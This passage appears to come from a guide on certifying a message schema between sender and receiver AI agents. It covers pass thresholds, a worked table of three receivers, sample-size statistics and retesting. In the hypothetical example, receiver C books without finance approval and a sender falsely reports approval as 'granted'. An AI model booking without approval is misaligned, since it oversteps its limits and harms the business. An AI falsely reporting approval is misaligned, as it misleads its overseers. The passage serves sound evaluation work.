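The testers set the pass thresholds before they start. The approval status must be correct in at least 78 of the 80 records. Each receiver may book without approval in at most 2 of 40 runs and must book in at least 36 of the 40 runs where finance has approved. It must also ask about at least 16 of the 20 contradictory records.

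Suppose the senders state the approval status correctly in only 61 of 80 records with the original Lyon schema, in which the field is optional. The schema fails before any receiver is involved. With the field required, they get 79 right, and in the remaining record a sender writes "granted" although approval is pending. The receivers then produce these results:

| Receiver | Booked without approval | Booked with approval | Asked about a contradiction | Result |
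|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 19 of 20 | Pass |
| B | 1 of 40 | 37 of 40 | 17 of 20 | Pass |
| C | 7 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 8 of 20 | Fail |

The false record led each of the three receivers to make one forbidden booking. They had no reason to doubt it, so the sender was at fault. Receiver C made six more forbidden bookings from correct records. In the control, A and B made no forbidden bookings, but C booked in 3 of the 20 cases where a perfect record was marked "pending". Rewriting the schema alone is therefore unlikely to stop C from making forbidden bookings. A certificate would cover the new schema when used with the two senders and receivers A and B.

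Records with a missing or misspelled approval field need a separate check, because software should reject them before a model reads them. Testers should send these records through the library the team uses, since some libraries fill in a default value for a missing field. A well-formed record with a false "granted" is a fair test of the receiver only if the receiver can look up the real status.

A real test would have to be much larger. Even if a receiver made no forbidden bookings in 40 runs, its true error rate could be as high as about 7%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the testers would need 299 runs without a failure, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. The runs also have to be independent, since three forbidden bookings caused by the same false record are closer to one failure than to three. If records normally pass through several agents, the test should include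 the same number of handoffs, because repeated summaries lose more information than a single summary.

Two companies could run the test without showing each other their agents' internal work. The sender's company would produce records from agreed cases, and the receiver's company would run its own models on those records. They would share only the cases, the records and the final actions.

Storing the records also makes retesting less work. If the provider of receiver B updates the model, the team can run the new version on the 80 stored records. A new sender model has to write 40 new records, and A and B each have to read them, which takes another 80 runs. If the schema changes, the team has to repeat the whole test. A change to a prompt or harness counts as a change to the agent that uses it. The testers should keep some cases secret, because developers may otherwise adjust their prompts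 until their agents pass the known ones.

The test can cover only the conditions included in its cases. If a booking later fails because the venue required a deposit first, the team would have to add cases about deposits, probably add a new field, and test the schema again.
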